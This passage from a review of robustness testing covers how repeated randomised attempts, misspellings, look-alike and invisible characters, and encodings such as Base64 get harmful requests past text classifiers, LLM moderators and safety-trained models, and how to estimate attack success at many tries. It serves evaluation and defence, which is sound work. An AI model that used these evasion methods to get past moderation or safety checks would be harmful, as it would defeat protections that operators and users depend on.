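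Zhang and colleagues used 100 requests per condition, so they treat differences below about 0.15 as inconclusive. Repeating a run moved the harm gap by up to 0.06, even with random sampling turned off. They also set all their thresholds on the same 200 requests they reported on, contrary to the first step of the list above. All four models are small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but the reason for including harmless requests does not depend on those figures.

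### Repeated attempts

All of these figures come from one answer per request. A sender who gets a refusal can respell the request and try again, and Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated random noise can eventually get past many models (see "Finding where safety-trained models fail"). If each try succeeds with a fixed chance *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

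1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the chance of success on each try, *p*, is 0.5 per cent, the chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.995^100, or 61 per cent, so the sender has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The average chance per try is not enough to work out what share of a set of requests will succeed after repeated tries. Suppose half the requests have a 1 per cent chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but after 100 tries at each request the sender has succeeded on only 32 per cent of them. The difference is much larger after 1,000 tries, when the sender has succeeded on 50 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if every request had a 0.5 per cent chance.

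A defence that leaves the average success rate of a single try unchanged can still change the risk from someone who keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but individual requests' chances of success became much more varied.

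The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, *N*. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that an attack that alters letters and capitals at random did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth. A comparison of defences should therefore give results for several values of *N*.

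The direct way to measure success within *N* tries is to make at least that many. If a tester makes *M* tries on a request and *k* of them succeed, the estimate is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *N* tries that contain no success. For 100 tries with two successes, and *N* = 10, it comes to (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 81 per cent, so the estimate is 19 per cent. The tester then averages the estimates over all requests.

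*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which uses the estimator to score programming tests, shows that putting the observed rate into the earlier formula instead gives results that are consistently too low. The formula's curve flattens as *p* grows, so overestimating *p* raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. With the observed rate of 2 per cent, the earlier formula gives 18 per cent.

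### Replaying one altered text

Both formulas assume that every try is a fresh draw, which for random respelling means a new alteration as well as a new answer. A tester who has the model answer one altered version 100 times measures only how often that version works.

Suppose that one alteration in ten gives a 10 per cent chance of success per answer and the rest give none. A tester who tries a hundred fresh alterations, with one answer each, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A tester who collects a hundred answers to a single alteration has only about a 10 per cent chance, because nine times out of ten that alteration never works. If the chosen alteration does work and the tester treats each answer as if it came from a fresh alteration, the estimate will be far too high.

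In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) distinguishes between resubmitting the same altered request and trying a new alteration each time, and proves that, for a given request, resubmitting is never more effective on average than trying the same number of new alterations. Resubmitting can still be worthwhile for an attacker if extra answers are easier to get than new alterations, so a thorough test reports results for both.

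Attackers who learn from each refusal also break the assumption, because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes such adaptive attacks from its estimates.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

The exact estimator cannot estimate the chance of success over more tries than the tester has made, and making thousands of tries on each request takes a lot of compute. Extrapolating from the observed success rates fails mainly on requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.5 per cent chance of success per try has a 61 per cent chance of failing all of its first 100 tries. The tester would then estimate its chance as zero and predict that it will never succeed, even though it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

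Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how the chances are spread over the whole set of requests. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have chances close to zero. They choose the values of α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. For large *N*, the predicted attack success rate, as a share of requests, is then approximately

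1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. In most of their tests they used a version that starts from the success rate measured after *n* tries:

1 − (1 − measured rate) × (*n* / *N*)^α

For example, if 70 per cent of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share that has not succeeded falls from 30 per cent to about 12 per cent (30 × 0.1^0.4) after 1,000 tries, so the predicted success rate is about 88 per cent.

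Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The attack that alters letters and capitals was harder to predict, with average errors of about 3 points for their method and 19 for the naive one, and their worst single prediction was 6 points too low. Using only 80 of the 159 requests made the predictions slightly worse.

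They also used the formula in reverse to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to succeed on 95 per cent of requests. From 200 tries per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. An operator could use estimates this accurate to tell whether an attacker needs hundreds of tries or tens of thousands.

Kazdan and colleagues had earlier fitted the same kind of model, and they saved effort by moving on from a request once it had succeeded several times. Further tries on it would add little information, because requests with a 25 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of success will both succeed within a few tries. They spent the remaining tries on the hardest requests, which determine the result at large *N*. In simulations, this helped most when a set contained many easy requests and a few very hard ones.

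### The dispute over the power law

If the Beta model is right, the share of requests that have still not succeeded after *N* tries follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the share by the same factor. For any single request, the chance of still not having succeeded falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average falls more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and leave behind those with a tiny chance of success on each try. If there are enough of these, in the right proportions, the average follows a power law although no single request does. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the pattern because every request succeeded within the available tries, which left no group of very hard requests to slow the average's fall.

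Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the resisting share fell as a power law when the attack text was weak or absent. On weaker models, strong attack text added an exponential term, which made the share fall much faster. They attribute this to a strong attack giving even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful answer.

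Biroli disputes both the power law and this account of the exponential fall. He made up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests and found that the exponent, which should be constant under a power law, kept rising. For one model it went from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. He attributes the exponential fall to the limited number of requests. Every list has a hardest request, and once that is the only one left, the average follows that request's exponential curve. When he used longer lists, the fall began later.

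Biroli's own model assumes that the chances follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. He fitted it to 100 tries and predicted the share of requests that would still be resisted after up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by 1.6 for one language model and 1.9 for another.

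But in these long runs, Biroli added random noise directly to the tokens' embeddings rather than changing characters. His run with altered characters covered only 100 requests, with 100 versions of each. The general shape of his model held there, but the run was too short to show what happens at thousands of tries. He also did not repeat the attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Running those attacks on longer lists of requests would show whether the exponential fall moves later for them too.

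The Beta and log-normal models gave similar predictions up to a few hundred tries, so a team testing a defence can use either for a modest extrapolation from 100 tries. But a prediction for 10,000 tries depends heavily on which model is right.

### Errors by the judge

Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. After 1,000 tries per request, the test will report a successful attack on 63 per cent of requests.

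*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 answers, from several kinds of attack on four models, that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, to be harmful. False flags accounted for a particularly large part of the apparent success of repeated random character noise, which was allowed up to 10,000 tries per request. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did on average only slightly better than chance.

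The last result makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. Every answer in the sample had already been flagged as a successful attack by one judge, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged answers are the ones that determine an attack success rate. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If the reported rate is 60 per cent and half the flags are correct, the corrected rate is 30 per cent. They also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request, since a single flag may well be false.

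Zhang and colleagues had to discard their attack success rates because their jailbreak judge counted nearly every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. It flagged between 61 and 70 per cent of the answers to plain harmless requests.

Biroli had two judges score the same 12 million answers. One flagged 4.4 per cent as harmful and the other 0.3 per cent. He then labelled 500 answers by hand and estimated that 14 per cent of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79 per cent of the second's. The first judge was least reliable on the 20 hardest requests, where only 2 of the 97 flags it alone raised were correct. Since the hardest requests determine the success rate at large *N*, false flags on them distort the result most.

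The judges also missed harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both had passed, 3 were harmful. That is a very small number to extrapolate from, but if the same share of the roughly 3.8 million answers both judges passed in that run were harmful, the judges together missed about four times as many harmful answers as they caught. Hand-checking only flagged answers would not reveal this.

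## Finding where text classifiers fail

Error rates measure how often a filter fails, but a team also has to know what the filter's verdicts depend on to find out where it fails. In many classifiers, the verdicts depend on a handful of words, as researchers have shown since 2017 by altering a few letters in those words.

### How one changed letter can reverse a verdict

A simple spam classifier can work by learning a weight for every word in its dictionary. It adds up the weights in a message, turns the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and flags the message if the score is above 0.5. In the message "fast funding for your shop", for example, "funding" might have a weight of +2.5, because it was common in the spam the classifier learned from, while everything else adds up to −1.0. The sum is then 1.5 and the score 0.82, so the classifier flags the message.

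| Version of "funding" | What the classifier receives | Weight | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | funding | +2.5 | 0.82 | Flagged |
| One look-alike letter, whole-word dictionary | unknown word | 0 | 0.27 | Passed |
| One invisible character, subword tokens | fun, invisible character, d, ing | −0.8 | 0.14 | Passed |

In the second row, the classifier has a dictionary of whole words and maps any word outside it to a single entry, "unknown". That entry covers thousands of unrelated rare words, so its weight is close to neutral. Without the best evidence of spam, the score depends on the ordinary words that remain, and it falls below the threshold.

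A classifier with subword tokens doesn't need an "unknown" entry, but the pieces of a word can cause errors. In the third row, "fun" has a negative weight because it mostly appeared in friendly messages, so the altered word counts as evidence against spam.

Neural networks don't give each word one fixed weight, and they can sometimes infer a damaged word from its context. But they start from the same wrong tokens, and their training data may contain too little damaged text for them to learn to repair it.

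If the training data contained a lot of respelled spam, however, "unknown" would get a positive weight, and the classifier would start flagging harmless messages with unusual surnames.

### Toxicity scores and translation

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem on Perspective, the Google tool mentioned earlier. They took nine rude phrases from its demonstration website, where the phrases scored 79 to 91 per cent for toxicity. When they altered the offensive words by adding a dot or spaces between letters, doubling a letter or swapping two, the scores fell to between 2 and 20 per cent.

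Hosseini and colleagues had no access to the model, so they typed in phrases, read the scores and tried different edits until one worked. Because the study used nine phrases and hand-picked edits, it shows that such failures existed but not how common they were. The researchers also found Perspective somewhat robust to random changes in the offensive words. They did not test whether people could still read the edited phrases, though most could probably read a word with one extra dot.

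Two of their side observations fit the mechanism above. Perspective gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34 per cent, which suggests a default for unrecognised words. It also scored the same nine phrases at 65 to 84 per cent after the experimenters had negated them, mostly by adding "not". The score evidently depended more on the offensive word than on the meaning of the sentence, so it stayed high after negation but fell sharply when only the spelling changed.

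A classifier can label a text from a few telling words, but a translation program needs nearly all of the words. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) altered the source texts for three translation systems without using information from inside the models. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for German to English.

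| System | Plain | Human errors | Two letters swapped | Neighbouring key | Letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds words from characters | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Characters only | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| BPE tokens | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The artificial changes affected every word, except that swaps skipped words of fewer than four letters. The human errors came from collections of real mistakes and replaced only words with a recorded mistake, about 40 per cent of the German test text. They had a milder effect partly because they changed fewer words.

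The system with BPE tokens did worst on wrong-key typos, as the mechanism predicts. But the two character-based systems also failed, even though they received every letter, so unfamiliar tokens cannot be the whole explanation. All three systems had trained on clean text and had not learned to handle damaged words.

To check readability, Belinkov and Bisk gave a scrambled German sentence to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble. They tested only one person on one sentence, and text with every letter scrambled, as in the last column, would be much harder to read.

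### Altering the words that matter most

A filter's operator needs to know how few edits can get a text past the filter. In 2018, two studies automated the search for such edits by estimating how much each word contributes to the classifier's decision and then misspelling the most important ones.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, tested the program DeepWordBug on eight tasks, including spam detection and sorting news by topic. The program needed only the classifier's scores. In emails averaging 190 words, it changed one letter in each of up to 30 words. This reduced a word-based classifier's accuracy from 96.4 to 25.8 per cent, far below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the program chose the words at random, accuracy fell only to 67.8 per cent.

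Three further results support the account of unknown words:

- Replacing, deleting or inserting a letter worked about equally well, as it should if the classifier treats every misspelling as the same unknown word.
- Dictionaries of between 5,000 and 20,000 words made little difference, since a misspelled word is unlikely to be in any of them.
- A classifier that read single characters did better on the emails, falling from 95.6 to 76.4 per cent.

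However, the character-based classifier lost 48 per cent of its accuracy on average over the eight tasks, compared with 68 per cent for the word-based one. This agrees with Belinkov and Bisk's finding that access to the letters helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues limited the number of changed letters and relied on earlier psychological research for the claim that people can read text with a few typos. But their news items averaged only 41 words, so 30 misspellings would affect nearly three quarters of the words in an average item. Misspelling that many words at random should also hit most of the important ones, yet reported accuracy fell only from 90.5 to 89.3 per cent. The random comparison on short texts is therefore doubtful, and the emails are better evidence.

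*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) provides a cleaner comparison. Its program could insert a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, or replace the whole word with a related one. Replacing the whole word is not a character-level change, but the program did this less often than it made most of the other edits. The table shows the results for three toxic-comment classifiers, tested on comments that averaged 55 words. The success rate is the share of texts for which the program reversed the classifier's verdict.

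| Classifier | Accuracy on plain text | Success, random words | Success, chosen words | Share of words altered when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.5% | 1.4% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
| Convolutional network | 93.5% | 0.5% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| LSTM | 90.7% | 0.9% | 94.8% | 9.5% |

The random version altered 10 per cent of the words, about as many as the targeted one, but rarely changed the classifier's decision. It also did not adapt its edits to the classifier, so word choice may not explain the whole difference. A team that tests its filter only with random misspellings could easily conclude that the filter is robust.

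For these three classifiers, the program had full access and used the model's internal values to calculate each word's influence. It could also work from scores alone, by deleting one word at a time and recording how far the score fell. Using only scores, it reversed 60.1 per cent of Perspective's classifications while altering 5.6 per cent of the words. Any team can run the same deletion test on its own filter to find the words that most affect its classifications, then check whether the filter still works when those words are altered.

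Keeping a classifier secret helps only partly. Li and colleagues took the texts that had fooled each of their three classifiers and submitted them unchanged to other systems. Between 23 and 38 per cent of them also fooled Perspective. Different classifiers learn many of the same cues from similar data, so a sender can test texts on a public model first.

Li and colleagues also ran the most thorough readability check of the early studies. They collected 3,177 judgements from 297 online workers on 500 ordinary texts and 500 altered ones that had fooled a classifier. The workers correctly labelled 95.5 per cent of the ordinary texts and 94.9 per cent of the altered ones. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found only 30 per cent of the inserted errors. Judging whether a comment is rude is easier than recovering each word, but a moderation filter has to make that same judgement.

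### Look-alike and invisible characters

Misspellings are visible, and a spelling checker can catch some of them. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) instead replaced letters with similar-looking characters. One set of replacements only added an accent to each letter. A harder set used any character whose official Unicode name refers to the same letter, including some odd shapes. The program picked the letters at random and needed no information about the system under test.

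Six people tried to restore the original sentences. Even when the program could replace 80 per cent of the characters, they recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters on average, whichever set of replacements it used. They made hardly more mistakes with the accented letters than when copying plain text.

The computer systems did far worse. With 40 per cent of the characters replaced, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored less than 60 per cent of their normal result. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost about 40 per cent of its performance when 10 per cent of the characters were replaced. The accented letters did about as much damage as the harder set, although people found them much easier to read. Both sets were unfamiliar code points to the systems, so how odd a text looks to people is a poor guide to how badly a classifier will handle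 it.

Toxic-comment detection had the smallest loss in score, which reached 30 per cent only when the program replaced 90 per cent of the characters. But Eger and colleagues scored this task by the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, and guessing scores 50 per cent on that measure. A classifier that starts near 100 per cent and loses 30 per cent is therefore more than half the way to guessing.

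At a replacement rate of only 10 per cent, 24 per cent of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score, while 3 per cent of harmless comments received a higher one. In 55 per cent of the cases where the score fell, the program had happened to alter at least one of 20 listed offensive words. A sender who deliberately altered those words would presumably succeed more often.

Eger and colleagues tried several defences:

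- **Training on altered text.** They replaced a fifth of the characters in the training data. With half the characters replaced in the test, this recovered about 12 percentage points of the word-labelling program's normal performance.
- **Visual embeddings.** They gave the system an image of each character in place of a learned embedding, so that similar shapes would get similar values. This helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly harmed word labelling.
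- **Both together.** The combination recovered about 20 points in word labelling, more than the two gained separately.
- **Restoring the nearest ordinary letter.** This brought performance on accented text almost back to normal, with a small loss on plain text. On the harder set, it did worse than the combination on every task except toxic comments.

No defence fully restored performance. With 90 per cent of characters replaced, one task, grouping words into phrases, stayed below 60 per cent of its normal score even with the combined defence. Training with random replacement characters also helped, though less than training with similar-looking ones, so part of the benefit comes from exposure to damaged text of any kind.

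When people cannot see a change to a text, there is little doubt that they can still read it. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested invisible characters, exact look-alikes, and control codes that delete characters or change their order on the screen. One such change significantly weakened vulnerable models, and three made most models practically useless. The attacks did not require access to the models' internals, and they also affected commercial systems.

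Whether a change reaches the filter also depends on the channel. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) kept invisible and look-alike characters in its test of text-message spam filters, but had to leave out the control code that reverses the order of text because the messaging app corrupted it before sending. A team should send its test messages through the real service, since pasting them directly into the classifier may test changes that no user could send.

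### Dedicated filters in the age of language models

Newer classifiers have better tokenizers and much more training data, but some have failed in the same way. In 2024, the detection rate of Meta's first Prompt Guard, a small classifier meant to spot jailbreaks, fell from 100 to 0.2 per cent after a trivial change in spacing. According to Meta's documentation, its successor, Prompt Guard 2, uses a revised tokenization method intended to resist manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens. This addresses the cause directly, but operators should still test it on spaced text, including harmless requests.

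Detectors of AI-written text have the same weakness. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found that replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes cut one detector's success rate from 100 to 59 per cent.

### Language models as moderators of Chinese posts

An operator can also filter posts by asking a large language model to label each one. These models were trained on far more unusual text than a small classifier was, and Fillies and colleagues' experiment with misinformation suggested that they handle English respellings well. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 large language models on altered Chinese.

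Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are themselves characters. Decomposition writes these parts side by side, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces the parts with similar shapes from other writing systems, so 加 becomes カロ, two Japanese letters. A reader can recognise 加 in both versions from the shape, but neither contains its code point.

The researchers took 980 posts from three existing collections and marked the words that determined each post's label. They then altered only those words, only the surrounding text, or both. To make the comparison fair, they used a smaller set of 157 posts in which the marked words and the surrounding text had equal numbers of alterable characters. The models had to label each post as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too unclear to judge.

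Two people were shown 572 altered characters without context and identified the original 99.1 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence for decomposition, but judging by the percentages, only about 30 of the altered forms were cross-script. The test also used single characters, so it doesn't directly show how easily people read whole altered posts.

Wang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of posts to which a model gives the reference label, counting unusable answers as wrong. They also report the share of correct verdicts on the original posts that remain correct after the change, which this section calls retention. Retention is useful because the labels are debatable. Two annotators agreed only modestly on them before settling their differences, so a model can be marked wrong on a plain post for reasons unrelated to its characters.

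Over 176,916 comparisons, the changes had these effects:

| Words altered | Retention |
|---|---|
| Only the surrounding text | 81.6% |
| Only the words that determine the label | 77.3% |
| Both | 68.3% |
| Average | 75.7% |

Altering the decisive words did more harm than altering the rest, as in the English studies, but the difference was only about four points. These models evidently use more of the context than the older classifiers did, so altering the context can mislead them too.

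The models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful posts and flagged 4.7 points more of the other posts. The gap between the true and false positive rates therefore shrank by 10.8 points. The models had become worse at telling the two groups apart, so blocking more posts would not fix this.

Overall accuracy fell by 5.0 points because gains on some posts partly offset losses on others. The models were right about roughly half the original posts, and losing 24.3 per cent of those correct verdicts lowered accuracy by about 12 points. They regained about 7 points on posts they had previously got wrong. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Giving each model the same unaltered post twice would show how much.

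The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table shows results for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models on the 157 balanced posts, with cross-script substitution in both regions. The last column shows results with a warning added to the prompt that the text might be deliberately disguised.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, altered | Retention | Retention with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
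| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 65.0% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9% | 59.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 49.7% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 42.0% | 62.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 43.3% | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% | 33.8% | 48.0% | 64.6% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the six models on plain posts but lost a third of its correct verdicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost fewer than a tenth. Accuracy on normal text is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to moderate altered text. All six did better on decomposition. GPT-5.5 kept 83.0 per cent of its correct verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 98.1 per cent, though the two Claude models still kept only about 63 per cent.

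The percentages for GPT-5.5 correspond to 74 retained verdicts out of 111 without the warning and 86 out of 112 with it. Its accuracy on the altered posts rose from 49.7 to 57.3 per cent, or by 12 posts. Each model's retention figure is based on only about 100 originally correct verdicts, so it has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The improvement in GPT-5.4 mini is probably real, but the small changes in the Claude and Gemini models could be due to chance.

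Across all 12 models and all three choices of region, the warning raised average retention on cross-script text only from 76.2 to 77.6 per cent. With both regions altered, average retention rose from 66.7 to 70.8 per cent. The comparison may understate how much instructions can help, because even the prompt without the warning included a note that the text could be noisy or in mixed scripts and an instruction to work out the intended message. An operator who starts with a prompt that only requests a label might gain more from adding such instructions.

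Another option is to show the model a picture of the text. Pictures alone, with no warning, raised GPT-5.5's retention on fully altered cross-script posts from 66.7 to 76.1 per cent, about as much as the warning had. A picture contains the shapes but not the foreign code points, which suggests that the code points caused part of the problem. But pictures lowered GPT-5.5's retention on posts with decomposed characters from 83.0 to 71.2 per cent, so an operator who switched entirely to pictures would introduce a new weakness.

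Wang and colleagues also asked the models to copy out each altered post and restore its intended wording before judging it. In 25 per cent of cases the copy was too inaccurate, and in another 12 per cent the copy was good but the restored wording was wrong. In 33 per cent the model got both right and still chose the wrong label, so restoring the characters perfectly would remove only some of the errors. These shares depend on how strictly one compares the texts, and many of the wrong labels would have been wrong on the plain post too.

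## Finding where safety-trained models fail

Safety-trained models, like the moderating models Wang and colleagues tested, can read an altered text correctly and still judge it wrongly. The best-known explanation of why odd spelling can get past safety training starts from the fact that models learn to read and to refuse in different stages of training.

### Mismatched generalisation

During pretraining, a language model learns from a vast and varied body of text that includes typos, leet, many scripts and some encodings, so it picks up some ability to read all of them. Safety training comes later and uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the resulting gap mismatched generalisation. The model can handle some kinds of text that its safety training never covered, and it may answer a harmful request written that way because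 it never learned to refuse requests in that form.

If this is right, a model should refuse harmful requests in spellings close to those used in safety training and misunderstand spellings it cannot read. It should give harmful answers mainly to text that it can read but has not learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' main example was the Base64 encoding. They gave the models 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 per cent of the requests when they used one method based on Base64, compared with 3 per cent in plain text. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3 per cent of the encoded requests, because it could not understand most of them.

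Simple character-level changes were much less effective. When Wei and colleagues replaced letters with symbols, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of the 32 requests, compared with one in plain text, and Claude v1.3 gave none in either case. GPT-4 refused 84 per cent of the requests written with symbols, so its safety training evidently carried over to that spelling.

Wei and colleagues concluded that a larger model is not automatically safer, since it can read more kinds of text that its safety training missed. They also concluded that a safety mechanism has to be about as capable as the model it protects, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. However, they had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for the cause of the failures was indirect.

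Later work supports parts of the explanation. Long, Peng and colleagues report in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* that safety training often fails to carry over to forms of language it did not include. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined the internals of a chat model and found that the model's decision to refuse draws on only a narrow part of what it represents about right and wrong.

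### How well models read altered text

Mismatched generalisation can explain jailbreaks only if models can read badly altered text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* while looking for a way to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into chatbots. They inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark, so that a candidate would see a normal question but a chatbot would receive one full of noise. The table shows how many school-level maths problems several models solved with these characters added.

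| Model | Plain | One inserted after each character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 71 per cent of the problems when each visible character was followed by three invisible ones, which made three quarters of the text noise. Llama 3.1 70B, which was nearly as good on plain text, failed nine times out of ten with just one invisible character after each visible one. Larger models did better within each family, but size does not explain the differences between families.

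The kind of noise mattered as much as the amount. These results are all for Qwen3 30B:

- **Variety.** In one comparison, accuracy was 67 per cent when the noise was always the same invisible character and 2 per cent when it came at random from a set of 256.
- **Regularity.** Without thinking mode, the model solved 43 per cent of the problems with exactly one insertion after each character. When the number varied randomly between none and two, which is the same on average, it solved 26 per cent.
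- **Visibility.** Asterisks did far more damage than a single repeated invisible character. Inserting the letter "A" once after each character cut accuracy to 3 per cent, apparently because the tokenizer merged it with neighbouring letters into misleading tokens. The effect disappeared when the experimenters forced every character to be its own token.

Inserted characters split words into different tokens and add noise. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean problems split into single-character tokens. Qwen3 32B's score fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6 to 88.3, while the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B's fell from 58.9 to 24.0. So a large model can usually reconstruct a split word, and Llama's collapse came almost entirely from the noise. This helps to explain why the one-billion-parameter models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained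 failed on spaced letters.

Models may solve these problems as a person would, by noticing the pattern, skipping the noise and copying out the remaining letters before working on the answer. Qwen3 30B wrote out a cleaned version in 67 per cent of its answers, though Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 5 per cent. When Qwen's cleaned version was correct, it solved 93 per cent of the problems, compared with 33 per cent when it wrote none. Some of that difference may arise because the easier problems are also easier to clean up, but prompting for a cleaned version helped too. Telling Qwen to remove the meaningless characters raised its accuracy from 43 to 66 per cent, and a worked example raised it to 79 per cent. The same example raised Llama's accuracy from 10 to 51 per cent.

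But the models wrote the cleaned text in whole words, so they had apparently recognised each word before copying it. Accuracy also fell sharply as the text grew longer, although a rule for skipping every second character should work equally well throughout a text. The longest irrelevant introduction lowered Qwen's accuracy by about one percentage point on plain problems, but from 43 to 5 per cent on problems with one insertion per character.

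Zhuo and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the models implicitly denoise the text, giving more weight to the real characters layer by layer. As evidence, they found that some attention heads, the components that select which other tokens to draw on, focused mainly on real characters. They tested only insertions, on maths and programming problems.

Look-alike characters seem to be easier for models to read. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise most but not all of them. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested read harmful and harmless altered text about equally well, so a team can learn a good deal about what its model can read by using harmless text.

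### Losing the refusal without giving a harmful answer

The results so far fit mismatched generalisation, but a more direct test gave different results. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote 200 harmful requests in three ways: English with digits in place of letters, Arabic in Latin letters, and Hindi in Latin letters. Ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered each version once.

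The models refused 98 per cent of the requests in normal English and 48 per cent of those with digits in place of letters. The share of answers that addressed the request also fell, from 2.0 to 0.4 per cent, and 52 per cent of the answers to the requests with digits were about something else. Counting every answer other than a refusal as a success would therefore wrongly suggest that half the requests got through. Specific, usable harmful content appeared in at most 4.5 per cent of answers for any combination of model and rewriting.

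To test whether these models simply could not read the text, Bin Safi showed them each rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings and recorded which one they rated most likely. The models did not have to write an answer, so they could not refuse. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting were unusable because the model could not handle the question format. In the other twelve, the models identified the right meaning 22 to 80.5 percentage points more often than they addressed the request in a normal answer.

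Even when a model could identify what a request meant, it refused only 18 per cent of the time. Bin Safi concludes that the models can recover the meaning when asked for it but often do not while answering.

A second experiment supports this. Bin Safi asked five of the models to restore the normal spelling, then sent each one its own restored version as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations. For Hindi in Latin letters, Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 34 to 86 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the normal script. Refusals generally rose more when the model had restored the text more accurately, though each combination included only 50 requests.

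So for these models, safety training mostly worked on the restored text, and the failure came earlier. Mismatched generalisation could still occur in models that are better at decoding altered text. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, had the highest rate of harmful answers in romanised Arabic, though it was only 4 per cent.

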